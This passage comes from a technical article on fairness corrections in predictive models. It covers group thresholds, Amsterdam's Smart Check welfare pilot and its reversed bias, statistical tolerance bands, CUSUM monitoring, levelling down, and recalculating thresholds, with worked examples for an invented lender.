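Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with small groups in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*. They predicted deaths among intensive care patients and survival among cancer patients, and compared one threshold for everybody with a separate threshold for each racial or age group. In the larger groups of intensive care patients, separate thresholds changed precision and the true positive rate by less than 0.1. In smaller groups, such as patients under 30, they made performance worse. The results for cancer patients were similar.

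According to Afrose and colleagues, this probably happened because the thresholds fitted peculiarities of a small sample. Some groups had only a couple of hundred patients in the data used to choose the thresholds. Overall, 13.5% of the intensive care patients died, so a group of 200 would include about 27 deaths. If the model predicts 60% of those deaths, the standard error of that rate alone is more than 9 percentage points.

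These thresholds were chosen to give the best predictions within each group, not parity, so the study doesn't directly test whether group thresholds close gaps. But an organisation needs to estimate the same rates for either purpose. Afrose and colleagues' own method trains a model for each underrepresented group by duplicating some of that group's records, but they chose the threshold on all patients together for this reason.

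### A reversal in Amsterdam

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city corrected the model by reweighting the training data and applied the same threshold of 0.56 to everyone. Although the city did not use group-specific thresholds, the case is relevant because the correction looked successful in testing and the gap reversed after launch. It is a rare public record of such a reversal in a live system.

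The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the journalists' analysis, and an MIT Technology Review story that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the journalists found the results substantively the same.

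Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded sex, age and nationality. The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it measured the number of people wrongly flagged in each group as a share of everyone in that group. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, a gap of 4 percentage points.

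Other measures gave different results. Among applicants who didn't need investigating, the model flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch, a gap of 18 points. Among all the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch.

The city then gave less weight to past cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more weight to those in which the applicant had a Western nationality. It did the opposite for cases that had not needed investigation. On the test data, the gap by nationality almost vanished. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

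| Comparison | Original model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | About equal | Dutch more likely |
| Western and non-Western nationality | Non-Western almost twice as likely | Almost equal | Groups mostly reversed |
| Women and men | Men 14% more likely | Men still more likely | Women 22% more likely |

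The model processed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while Amsterdam's entry in the national register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city announced in November 2023 that it was stopping the project.

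Overshooting in the reweighting can't fully explain the results, because the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not tried to correct that gap. Reweighting by nationality might have affected women indirectly, through characteristics related to both nationality and gender. But the gap between men and women reversed only in the pilot, not on the test data, so something about the pilot itself was probably involved.

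One obvious difference was in the applicants. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of those cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of people. A model that learns from people under suspicion may misjudge applicants in general, and some groups more than others. Lighthouse Reports also suggests that the 0.56 threshold was too low. Raising it would have reduced wrongful flags, but Lighthouse doesn't think it would have fixed the reversal as easily.

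Chance may have contributed as well. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean it wrongly flagged about 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men, a gap of 3 points with a standard error of 1.8, which could plausibly be chance. If it wrongly flagged 30% of all applicants, the gap would be 6 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Readers therefore need the counts as well as the percentage difference to judge how strong the evidence for a reversal is.

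The original model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and the reweighting meant to correct the model had already widened that gap before the pilot. The city hadn't checked the results for parents. Simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) suggest that reweighting does the most harm to small groups in which the outcome is more common, and that neither parity measures nor overall accuracy reveals this harm. The paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

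Amsterdam did well to measure its caseworkers' decisions, which many organisations never do. It found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It also did well to keep measuring after launch, as the register entry had promised, and found the reversal within months, though by then the model was already affecting real applicants. According to the account republished by the Pulitzer Center, stopping the pilot returned applicants to a process biased in the same direction.

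### Deciding whether to correct a gap

An organisation should start with the signed gap, the number of people it is based on and a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The invented lender's starting gap is +15 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the interval runs from about +11 to +19 and the gap is clearly real. If the gap were +3 points with the same standard error, the interval would run from about −1 to +7, and a correction that removed 3 points might create a reversal where there had been no gap.

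The lender falls between Narla's two cut-offs, where the only evidence comes from the three health care models. All three improved with thresholds chosen on held-out data. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one dataset, so the lender should rely on its own test.

For that test, the lender needs three separate sets of records: one to train the model, one to choose the thresholds and one to measure the result. McConvey and colleagues divided the Canadian college's records this way. If possible, the last set should come from a later period, as in the four public programmes. The lender should look at it only once. If it keeps adjusting the thresholds until the gap in the last set looks good, that set has become part of the tuning and can no longer show how the thresholds perform on new data.

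When a group is too small to set a reliable threshold of its own, the safest option may be to leave it on the common threshold while collecting more data, though a real disadvantage may continue in the meantime. Combining several years of records can help if the group's scores haven't changed much over that period.

### Stopping inside a tolerance band

Tuning a gap to exactly zero gives a false sense of precision, so the organisation should decide beforehand how large a gap it will accept in either direction. The lender might accept any gap from −3 to +3 points and stop adjusting the thresholds once the gap on held-out data is within that range.

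The width of the band has to suit the amount of data. With 1,000 applicants in each group and a measured gap of zero, the lender's 95% interval is about −4.3 to +4.3 points, so the lender can't show that the true gap is within 3 points. That would take roughly 2,050 applicants per group. Mackin and colleagues' limit of 5 points on true positive rates also requires a large sample. With rates near 70%, a hospital would need about 650 cases in each group before a measured gap of zero ruled out a true gap larger than 5 points in either direction.

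The chance of a reversal also depends on where the lender stops within the band. If it moves B's threshold until the measured gap is zero, the chance of a reversal is 50%, and the chance of one larger than 3 points is about 9%. If it stops at a measured gap of +2 points, those chances fall to about 18% and 1%, but B stays 2 points behind on average. Stopping early makes sense only if the lender considers a reversal worse than an equally large gap in the original direction. If it considers them equally bad, it should aim for a measured gap of zero.

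The band is also useful after the thresholds are set. Suppose a clinic has true parity but resets its thresholds every quarter, using 50 new cases from each group. Each reset would replace parity with a random gap of about 9 points in either direction, so it would be better to leave the thresholds alone.

### Watching the gap after launch

Before a model affects anyone, the organisation can run it alongside its existing process on current applications. Amsterdam ran such a trial, but on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. A trial closer to launch would have been more likely to reveal the reversal before the model's flags had consequences.

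After launch, checking each month in isolation can miss a modest gap that persists. Narla uses a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total of how far the gap exceeds an allowance. With a limit of 10 points and 1 extra point of slack, the rule is

new total = old total + this period's gap − 11 points, or zero if that is negative

An alarm goes off when the total passes 10 points. A steady gap of 15 points adds 4 points to the total each period, so it triggers the alarm in the third period, while a steady gap of 10 points never triggers it.

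Narla tested this method on simulated data for the 21 corrected models. Nine set off the alarm within two periods because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Five more had met the limit at launch and set off the alarm seven or eight periods after their gaps began to return. The other seven never set it off. This shows that the method works as designed, but Narla chose how the gaps would change, moving each one 60% of the way back to its original value.

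Amsterdam's gap instead passed zero and reversed direction, so a monitor needs to track which group the gap favours. Narla's version uses only the size of the gap, so its total would stay at zero if the gap changed from +8 to −8 points. An organisation can fix this by keeping separate totals for gaps favouring A and gaps favouring B, and by setting the allowance at the edge of its own tolerance band.

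Small batches cause false alarms. If a clinic has 50 cases per group each month and the true gap is zero, chance alone produces a measured gap above 21 points about once every four years. A gap that large sets off Narla's alarm in a single month, and runs of smaller gaps would set it off more often. Larger batches reduce false alarms but delay the warning. While a lender waits for repayment data, it can watch selection rates and the spread of scores, since a sudden shift in either suggests that the old thresholds no longer fit.

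After an alarm, the organisation should first look for the cause, such as a new model version, a change in who applies or a fault in the data. If the thresholds need to change, it should choose them using more records than the batch that raised the alarm. With only 50 cases per group, the new thresholds would again leave a gap of about 9 points, and the organisation would not know in advance which group it would favour.

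## Losses that an equal rate can hide

The gap between two groups' rates can stay at zero on new data even though the correction that closed it made people worse off. The gap doesn't show whether either rate rose or fell, or whether the same people in each group are still selected.

### Several ways to reach zero

The invented lender starts by approving 40% of group A and 25% of group B. It has at least three ways to close the gap:

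| What the lender does | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Signed gap | Total loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 25% | +15 points | 650 |
| Lowers B's threshold | 40% | 40% | 0 | 800 |
| Moves both thresholds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 0 | 650 |
| Raises A's threshold | 25% | 25% | 0 | 500 |

The last row is levelling down, because 150 people in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. The gap is zero after all three corrections, so neither its size nor its sign distinguishes them.

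Raising A's threshold can be justified. If the lender has been approving A applicants who were likely to default, it has a reason to raise the threshold whatever B's selection rate is. If the lender has money for exactly 650 loans, every extra loan to B has to come from A. Moving both thresholds then transfers loans from A to B, which is easier to defend than a loss that helps nobody.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise the usual definition of fairness as reducing gaps between groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. They argue that many current fairness measures lead to levelling down, which narrows gaps by making some or all groups worse off without helping any. In image recognition, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* found that fairness methods made classifiers worse for every group, especially the groups with the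 best results. In the tasks that *Software Fairness Dilemma* tested, by contrast, the privileged group's losses were closer to a transfer of benefits to the unprivileged group.

### When the best rule lowers both groups' rates

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, worked out when a parity requirement must help the group that is behind and when it can hurt both groups. They studied the rule that minimises errors, weighted by their seriousness, while keeping the gap between groups in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates within a set limit. They assumed that the decision-maker knows everyone's true probability of having the outcome, so small samples and poor algorithms can't explain their results.

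In the first setting, the rule can use group membership at the time of the decision. If the gap between the two groups' rates exceeds the limit, the best rule raises the threshold for the group with the higher rate and lowers it for the other. The two rates therefore never move in the same direction, and a stricter limit moves them at least as far. Precision tends to rise in the group that had the higher rate, which loses its lowest-scoring selected members, and to fall in the other group, which gains people who score lower than those already selected.

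The best rule would therefore not lower A's rate from 40% to 25% while leaving B's at 25%. But the lender might instead raise A's threshold alone because that is the cheapest way to satisfy a regulator, and then the theorem would not apply.

In the second setting, the rule can't use group membership at the time of the decision, although the developers know it when they design the rule. The best rule then adjusts each person's threshold according to how typical their other characteristics are of each group. For demographic parity, if c is the original threshold and A is ahead, a person with characteristics x faces the threshold

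c + λ × [P(A given x) / P(A) − P(B given x) / P(B)]

where λ sets the strength of the correction. People who look like typical members of A face a higher threshold, even if they belong to B. Yang and colleagues call people who look like members of the other group *masked candidates*.

Suppose another lender also approves 400 of 1,000 applicants from A and 250 of 1,000 from B, but can't use group membership. Of the people it approves, 250 work in one industry and have scores barely above the threshold; 200 of them belong to A and 50 to B. If the lender refuses all 250, it approves 200 people from each group. Both selection rates fall to 20% and the gap falls from +15 points to zero, but the correction was meant to help B, and 50 people in B lose their loans because of it.

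Yang and colleagues give a condition under which this must happen. For each type of applicant, they divide the loss from changing the decision by the amount that the change would narrow the gap. If this ratio is always lower for refusing A-like applicants than for accepting B-like ones, the best rule only changes acceptances to refusals, so neither group's rate can rise. In the opposite case, it only changes refusals to acceptances, so neither rate can fall.

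These conditions are hard to meet. The first can hold only if the original model accepted nobody who looked more like B than A. When neither condition holds, each group's rate can rise or fall, and tightening the limit can change the direction. For example, a loose limit might leave B's rate below its starting point, while a strict one might leave it above. These results are theoretical. The paper leaves its proofs and simulations to a longer version and doesn't show how often levelling down happens in practice.

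### Narrower gaps with more errors

Ghai and colleagues measured what real corrections did to each group's *false negative rate*, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, or 100% minus the true positive rate. On the Adult income data, 13 of their corrections and combinations of corrections narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates:

| Effect on the false negative rate | Corrections |
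|---|---|
| Fell for both women and men | 3 |
| Fell for women and rose for men | 5 |
| Other cases in which it rose for at least one group | 5 |

The last five probably raised the miss rate for both groups. Models trained on these data tend to miss more high earners among women than among men, so raising only women's miss rate would have widened the gap.

Whether the middle five corrections succeeded depends on how far one trusts the income records. If the records are a fair target, these corrections misclassified some high-earning men to reduce a gap that affected women, a kind of trade that Ghai and colleagues call "self-defeating and unethical". They also present the opposing view, that past discrimination shaped the records and equal outcomes matter more than matching them. On that view, some of the new "errors" may be justified. But it is hard to see who benefits when a correction misses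 more high earners of both sexes.

Corrections can raise the selection rate of the group they are meant to help while making predictions for that group worse. Across four datasets, applying three corrections together raised the unprivileged group's average selection rate from 34% to 44%, but lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, from 63% to 49%. The privileged group's F1 score fell by less, from 69% to 61%.

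### Who gains and who loses within a group

Two rules can select the same share of a group but choose different people. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) compared group thresholds with methods that use group membership during training but not when making predictions.

In an artificial hiring example, past employers had hired purely on experience, and women had less of it on average, 5 years against 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A hidden method almost equalized the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

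The other example used real applications to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. The data covered about 9,000 applicants over 11 years, and the researchers set aside half for testing. Men's and women's admission rates were within 1% of each other, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one ordinary model and one with the hidden correction.

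The correction changed the decisions for 43 students from admission to rejection. Five of these students were women, all with characteristics more typical of male applicants. Many of the students it newly admitted were men who resembled female applicants. The model had little information about gender, because country, interests and the other available facts predicted it only slightly better than chance.

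The experiment shows that a correction can take places from women it is supposed to help, and that neither sex's overall admission rate would reveal this. It doesn't show how common this harm is, because there were only five such women among roughly 4,500 test applicants and the bias was artificial.

Group thresholds avoid the problem because they don't change anyone's score, so nobody in B can lose a loan to a lower-scoring member of B. If the lender also never raises B's threshold, every B applicant it would have approved before will still be approved.

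A strong point in favour of group thresholds is that they select the highest-scoring people in each group. This also explains why they do well on accuracy, because once the lender has decided what share of each group to select, it makes the fewest errors by taking the highest scorers. A hidden method that selects the same shares must either choose the same people or replace some of them with people who score lower.

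Lipton and colleagues tested this on five public datasets. They set the group thresholds so that accuracy matched that of the hidden method. The table shows the lower group's selection rate as a percentage of the higher group's, so 100% means parity.

| Prediction | Groups | No correction | Hidden method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
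| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee leaving | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer leaving | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The hidden method's best improvement, from 49% to 84% when predicting which customers would leave, came almost entirely from lowering the higher selection rate. The share of married customers it selected rose from 15% to 16%, while the share of unmarried customers fell from 30% to 19%. This may not be a loss to unmarried customers, since being listed as likely to leave might bring a discount or nothing at all. But if the selection were for loans, the same change would be very close to levelling down.

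### How much each correction reshuffles people

In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured the reshuffling by applying seven corrections to neural networks on five datasets and correlating each model's rankings of people before and after correction. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order reversed.

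Group thresholds scored 1 on every dataset because they don't change the model's scores, so the order within each group stays the same. The corrections that altered the training data or the training itself all changed the order, but by very different amounts. One that edits the data to make group membership harder to infer scored between 0.77 and 0.99. Another, which learns a new representation of each person, scored between 0.22 and 0.57, and its ranking within each sex on the Adult data was close to random. A third method scored −0.76 on law school records, almost reversing the original ranking.

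The coin-tossing version of equalized odds also scored 1, but this is misleading because the method leaves applicants' scores unchanged and then changes randomly chosen decisions within each group. A high-scoring applicant can lose out to a low-scoring one, and running the method again may change who loses out. The advantage of group thresholds therefore depends on the thresholds being fixed, and an organisation that adds randomness loses some of it.

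Some corrections achieved parity by selecting almost nobody or everybody. On the Adult data, the method that learns new representations predicted a high income for only 0.5% of people, although 23.9% have one. The gap between groups was half a percentage point in selection rates and zero in true positive rates. Accuracy was still 77%, compared with 81% for the original model, because most people in the data have low incomes. On Dutch census data, the same method selected 100% of people, again with a gap of zero.

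On the Adult data, group thresholds reduced the gap between men's and women's selection rates from 26 percentage points to half a point, but they also lowered the overall rate from 24.7% to 16.7%. If a third of the people tested were women, as in the full dataset, women's rate rose from about 7% to 16% and men's fell from about 33% to 17%. The rates moved in opposite directions, as Yang and colleagues' theorem predicts, but men's rate fell by much more than women's rose.

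Keeping the original ranking is desirable only if the ranking is right. Goethals and colleagues prove that group thresholds can fully correct biased scores only if the scores still put the members of each group in the correct order. For example, if a model underrates every woman by 10%, a threshold 10% lower for women fixes the problem. If it underrates mothers but not other women, mothers still rank below women who are no better qualified, even with a lower threshold for all women. Some changes to the ranking would then be an improvement, but the organisation needs evidence of the bias against mothers to tell useful changes from arbitrary ones.

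### Subgroups defined by two characteristics

A correction can also narrow the gaps by race and by sex while making decisions worse for an *intersectional subgroup*, a group defined by two characteristics, such as Black women. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, looked for losses in these subgroups across four prediction tasks from US census surveys. The study included group thresholds set to achieve equalized odds.

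Tomar examined every case in which a correction narrowed a racial gap or a gap between the sexes by at least 1 percentage point. A case counted as a hidden regression if the largest gap between intersectional subgroups grew by at least 1 point, or if accuracy in the worst-served subgroup fell by at least half a point. Group thresholds produced hidden regressions in 94.2% of 15,147 cases. But rerunning the uncorrected model with a different random seed and sample also produced hidden regressions in 55.0% of comparable cases, so the 94.2% figure greatly overstates the effect of the thresholds.

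It also reflects a change of aim. The tool chose thresholds for the best balanced accuracy, whereas the uncorrected model used its ordinary threshold, much as in Narla's consumer-lending result. Tomar therefore repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy:

| Measure | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden regressions with group thresholds | 94.2% | 74.6% |
| Hidden regressions from rerunning the uncorrected model | 55.0% | 50.2% |
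| Average loss for the whole population | 13.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Average loss in the worst-served subgroup | 13.3 points | 3.2 points |

Under balanced accuracy, group thresholds still cause hidden regressions 24 points more often than a rerun does, compared with 39 points under plain accuracy. The average loss in the worst-served subgroup falls much more, to about a quarter of its size under plain accuracy, and is smaller than the loss for the population as a whole.

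Tomar concludes that the thresholds leave every subgroup worse off rather than concentrating the harm on one. This fits equalized odds, which can't perform better for any group than the model does for the group it predicts worst. Tomar's conclusion doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who equalized only one rate at a time and measured how often people are selected. A subgroup can be selected more often even when decisions about its members become less accurate.

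An auditor who refused to give up more than 1 point of plain accuracy would have rejected over 98% of these cases anyway. Among the remaining 256, the rate of hidden regressions was 61.7% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), so it may be no higher than the 55.0% from a rerun. This is reassuring for auditors with a strict accuracy limit. However, because the limit uses plain accuracy, it probably excludes many thresholds because their aim changed, rather than because of losses caused by parity.

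When accuracy in the worst-served subgroup fell, group thresholds did change which subgroup was worst served more often than reruns did (73.4% of cases, compared with 58.4%). An organisation that monitors only the subgroup with the lowest accuracy before the correction could therefore miss the one that needs attention afterwards.

### Reporting changes in both directions

Ghai and colleagues call for fairness measures that favour narrowing a gap without raising any group's error rates. An organisation doesn't need a new formula to start doing this. For each group, it can report the rate before and after the correction, the number of people who gained the decision and the number who lost it. The invented lender's report might compare three corrections, each of which reduces the gap to zero:

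| Correction | Group | Selection rate | Gained a loan | Lost a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower B's threshold | A | 40% → 40% | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 25% → 40% | 150 | 0 |
| Raise A's threshold | A | 40% → 25% | 0 | 150 |
| | B | 25% → 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain the model with group membership hidden | A | 40% → 33% | 40 | 110 |
| | B | 25% → 33% | 120 | 40 |

The rates alone show the levelling down in the second correction. In the third, B's rate hides the 40 people who lost loans, because another 120 gained them. Fixed thresholds on unchanged scores can cause gains or losses within a group, but not both. If a group has people in both columns, the correction has changed which members get loans as well as how many, and the lender should be able to explain why.

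Once the lender knows who repaid, it should divide the counts into good and bad borrowers. Losing 110 loans in A means something different if 100 of those people would have defaulted. The lender should also give the same figures for intersectional subgroups and state the smallest subgroup it reports separately. Tomar recommends naming the worst-served subgroup and stating how often a rerun of the audit names a different one. For a retrained model, a rerun without any correction would also show how many of the changed decisions are due to ordinary noise.

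This requires no demographic data beyond what the lender already has, but the lender needs two decisions for each person, one under the old rule and one under the new. Before launch, the lender can get both from held-out data. After launch, it has to keep running the old rule in the background, because comparing this year's applicants with last year's would mix the effect of the correction with any change in who applied.

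## Moving both thresholds after a reversal

Suppose the invented lender lowered group B's threshold to 0.45 and left group A's at 0.60. It now approves 400 of A's 1,000 applicants and 490 of B's, so the gap in approval rates (A minus B) has gone from +15 percentage points to −9. Raising B's threshold to 0.50 would make the selection rates equal without changing anything for A. The lender needs to move both thresholds only if it must also meet another condition, such as making a fixed number of loans.

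### A procedure in five steps

1. Fix the order of the groups, and write down whether the decision is a benefit or a burden.
2. Measure the signed gap on held-out data, with an interval that shows the sampling error.
3. Declare a reversal only if the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance band, on the opposite side from the original gap.
4. Calculate the two thresholds together, subject to whatever else must hold. One of them may not need to move.
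5. Check the new thresholds on a further sample that played no part in the earlier steps.

No published experiment appears to test this whole sequence, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on separate studies of its parts.

### Establishing that the gap has reversed

A test designed for the original gap can miss a reversal. Tang, Xie and Zhu (*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, 2026) test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance in a direction the auditor fixes beforehand, and they point out that finding a disparity in the opposite direction takes a separate test. An auditor who set up the test when A was ahead and only reran it after the correction would find no violation, even though B is now 9 points ahead.

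*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests for a gap in either direction by checking whether it lies outside an interval, which needn't be symmetric. For example, a lender that considers a reversal worse than an equally large gap in A's favour could choose an interval of −2 to +4 points. The lender would still have to check the gap's sign to know which limit it had crossed.

The interval around the measured gap may also not show whether the gap is meaningful. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) evaluated their company's software, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. They compared error rates between groups in 7,166 cases. They treat a difference as negligible if its 95% interval is entirely within 5 points of zero,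 meaningful if the interval is entirely outside that range, and inconclusive if it crosses an edge. The differences by race and ethnicity were small, but the results were inconclusive because the samples were also small.

With a tolerance of 3 points and 1,000 applicants per group, the same rule gives the lender these results:

| Measured gap | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −9 points | −13.3 to −4.7 | Reversal |
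| −5 points | −9.3 to −0.7 | Inconclusive |
| 0 | −4.3 to +4.3 | Inconclusive |

This makes false alarms rare, but it misses many real reversals. If the true gap were −5 points, the lender would declare a reversal only about 15% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore offer a more sensitive test for early warnings, which gives more false alarms when the gap is near the limit. The lender could use the sensitive test to decide when to collect more data and the strict one to decide when to change its thresholds.

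### Calculating the new thresholds

The lender has several ways out of the reversed state:

| What the lender does | A's threshold | B's threshold | A approved | B approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.45 | 400 | 490 | 890 |
| Moves only B's threshold | 0.60 | 0.50 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Moves only A's threshold | 0.525 | 0.45 | 490 | 490 | 980 |
| Moves both and keeps 890 loans | 0.5625 | 0.475 | 445 | 445 | 890 |
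| Moves both and makes 650 loans | 0.65 | 0.55 | 330 | 320 | 650 |

Raising only B's threshold means 90 fewer approvals in B. Lowering only A's threshold adds 90 loans to people in A with scores between 0.525 and 0.60, and if the scores are accurate, 36 to 43 of those loans will default.

A fixed total adds a second equation. If K is the number of loans and n is the number of applicants in each group, the thresholds must satisfy

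R_A(t_A) = R_B(t_B)

n_A R_A(t_A) + n_B R_B(t_B) = K

Both groups must therefore have a selection rate of K / (n_A + n_B). For 890 loans and 2,000 applicants, that is 44.5%, or 445 people from each group. Lowering A's threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 would add 60 approvals. The lender needs only 45, so it lowers the threshold three-quarters of that distance, to 0.5625. Raising B's threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 would remove 90 approvals. The lender needs to remove 45, so it raises the threshold half that distance, to 0.475. These estimates assume that scores are evenly spread between the thresholds in the lender's table. With real records, the lender can count down each group's ranking to the 445th person.

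To make 650 loans with no gap, a lender would approve 325 applicants from each group. The nearest thresholds in the table give 330 and 320, a gap of +1 point, which is within a 3-point tolerance. Both thresholds have to move for any total other than 800 or 980.

A minimum selection rate can have a similar effect. Suppose the lender has promised to approve at least 42% of each group. Moving only B's threshold would break the promise, and moving only A's would keep it but require 90 extra loans. To keep the promise with the fewest loans, the lender would move both thresholds, to about 0.583 for A and 0.489 for B, and approve 420 people from each group.

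### A second measure of parity

An organisation may also want to close two gaps at once. In the COMPAS example, raising the threshold for Black defendants from 0.45 to 0.50 and lowering everyone else's to 0.40 nearly closed the gaps in both false and true positive rates. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* also shows what each change does alone:

| Threshold for Black defendants | Threshold for everyone else | False positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
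|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 34.3% / 22.0% | +12.3 points | +13.5 points |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 44.8% / 32.5% | +12.3 points | +11.0 points |

Moving either threshold by 0.05 leaves the same gap in false positive rates, but the two changes affect defendants differently. Raising the threshold for Black defendants spares some of them from being wrongly labeled high risk. Lowering it for everyone else helps no Black defendant and wrongly labels another tenth of the other defendants who would not reoffend. Moving both thresholds includes the second change, so it also wrongly labels more of those other defendants.

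Setting a separate threshold for each group can't always make two measures equal across the groups. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* proves this for precision and negative predictive value, the share of people below the threshold who don't have the outcome. Suppose a model is almost always right about one group but gives many people in the other a score of 0.5. Both measures will be high in the first group wherever the threshold falls. In the other group, everyone with a score of 0.5 lands on the same side of the threshold, which lowers one of the two measures.

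### A fixed number of places in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had capacity to prepare support plans for about 150 people likely to return to the criminal justice system. *Case Study* describes how researchers there calculated the cut-offs for all racial and ethnic groups together, aiming for equal true positive rates:

1. Sort each group from the highest score to the lowest, using past records with known outcomes.
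2. At each position in the list, calculate the share of the group's true cases found so far.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share.
4. Take people from the top of the merged list until all 150 places are full.

The number taken from each group becomes that group's number of places in the next period. This works like the lender's equations, except that the rates depend on outcomes as well as scores.

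Without the correction, 109 of the 150 people selected returned, a precision of 72.7%. Equalizing the true positive rates reduced precision to 70.7%, or three fewer correct predictions. Lamba and colleagues explain that the loss in precision can be this small because, when far more people need help than a programme can serve, the correction can replace some high-risk people with others at nearly the same risk.

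The researchers also calculated how many places the office would need if nobody on the original list was to lose one. It would need 218 to equalize true positive rates and 228 to make them proportional to how often each group returned. With only 150 places, equalizing the rates gave Hispanic people many more places than the uncorrected model did, but gave Black people fewer. Making the rates proportional left the number of places for Black people about the same.

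### Comparing people who only just qualify

A lender can select both groups at equal rates and still hold them to different standards. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the outcomes of *marginal candidates*, the people whose scores are right at the threshold. If marginal borrowers in B repay less often than those in A, the lender is applying a lower standard to B.

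Comparing all successful applicants would be easier, but their average outcome also depends on how many of them are far above the threshold. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) simulated decisions with group-specific thresholds and found that comparing averages often indicated discrimination against the group the decision-makers had favoured. In those cases, a correction based on the averages would favour that group even more. When the paper's own test detected discrimination, it nearly always identified the disadvantaged group correctly, but it detected less discrimination when base rates differed substantially.

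When the test of marginal candidates shows a difference, DiCiccio and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for the advantaged group, lowering it for the disadvantaged group, or both. (They describe the advantaged group as held to the *higher* standard, which must be a slip, because raising its threshold would then widen the difference.) Many pairs of thresholds give equal marginal outcomes, so the organisation can add a further requirement. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that if outcomes and scores vary continuously, at least one such pair also keeps the overall selection rate unchanged.

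Equal marginal outcomes can conflict sharply with equal selection rates. If the invented lender's scores are accurate, equal marginal outcomes require a common threshold. To keep the total at 890 loans, that threshold would be about 0.51, and the lender would approve 507 people from A and 383 from B, a gap of about +12 points. Thresholds of 0.5625 for A and 0.475 for B meet both criteria only if B applicants who score 0.475 repay as often as A applicants who score 0.5625. The lender therefore needs to decide which measure to use before it tries to correct the −9-point gap.

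Lowering a threshold is harder than raising one because outcomes are missing for people below it. The lender knows how B's borrowers with scores from 0.45 to 0.475 performed, but it has never lent to A applicants with scores below 0.60. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the people just above the threshold, but call such estimates "merely suggestive". An organisation can change the thresholds and test again, or temporarily lower one of them to collect the missing outcomes.

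Their experiments concern the test itself, not the change of thresholds. One shows that repeated records can produce a misleading reversal. They simulated 50,000 records for each of two groups, then added ten people to one group, each with 1,000 records and unusually good outcomes. When the analysis treated every record as independent, those ten people reversed which group appeared to have the advantage. Accounting for repeated records from the same person restored the original result. A lender with many repeat customers should therefore base its intervals on people, not on loans.

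### Reject-option classification

The best-known method that moves both thresholds is *reject-option classification*, which the textbook example of citizens and noncitizens used. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, start from the idea that bias mostly affects borderline cases, because a very strong candidate will usually succeed anyway. Their main version works like this:

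1. Choose a number θ between 0.5 and 1.
2. Treat every score from 1 − θ to θ as uncertain.
3. Within that band, give the favourable decision to everyone in the deprived group and the unfavourable one to everyone in the favoured group.
4. Outside the band, use the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

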